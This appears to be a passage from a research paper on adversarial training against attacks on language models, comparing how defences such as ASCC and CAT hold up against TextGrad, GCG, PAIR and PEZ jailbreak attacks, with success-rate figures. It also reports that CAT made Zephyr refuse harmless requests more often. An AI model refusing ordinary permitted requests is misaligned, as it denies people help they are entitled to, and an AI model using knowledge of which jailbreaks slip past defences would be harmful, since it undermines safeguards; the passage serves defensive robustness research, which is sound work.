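These results seem to conflict with the 7.02% that ASCC kept under TextGrad, most likely because the attacks used different substitutes. Dong and colleagues gave the attacker the same synonym lists they used in training. Most of TextGrad's candidates are not synonyms, so they probably lie outside the hulls. The number of inner steps, the datasets and the text lengths also differed. Running TextGrad with ASCC's synonym lists would separate these causes.

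Containment cannot explain the protection for language models, because GCG appends 20 tokens and the longer prompt lies in no ball around the original. CAT must teach the model something more general. Part of that is probably to refuse more often, since CAT halved the share of harmless requests that Zephyr answered.

This effect depends on how an attack changes the wording. GCG adds a suffix to the request without changing its words, while PAIR can replace all of them. On Llama 3 8B, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5%, but PAIR's rose slightly from 67.5% to 70.0%. On Qwen2.5 14B, GCG's rate fell from 70.0% to 5.0%, and PAIR's only from 82.5% to 72.5%.

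Easley and Farquhar use the first third of the model's own layers as the attacker, which avoids choosing a ball or a hull. Gradient descent alternates between training these layers to produce internal states that bring back the unwanted behaviour and training the next third to remove that behaviour. The resulting models blocked over 99% of attacks by PEZ, which searches for real tokens.
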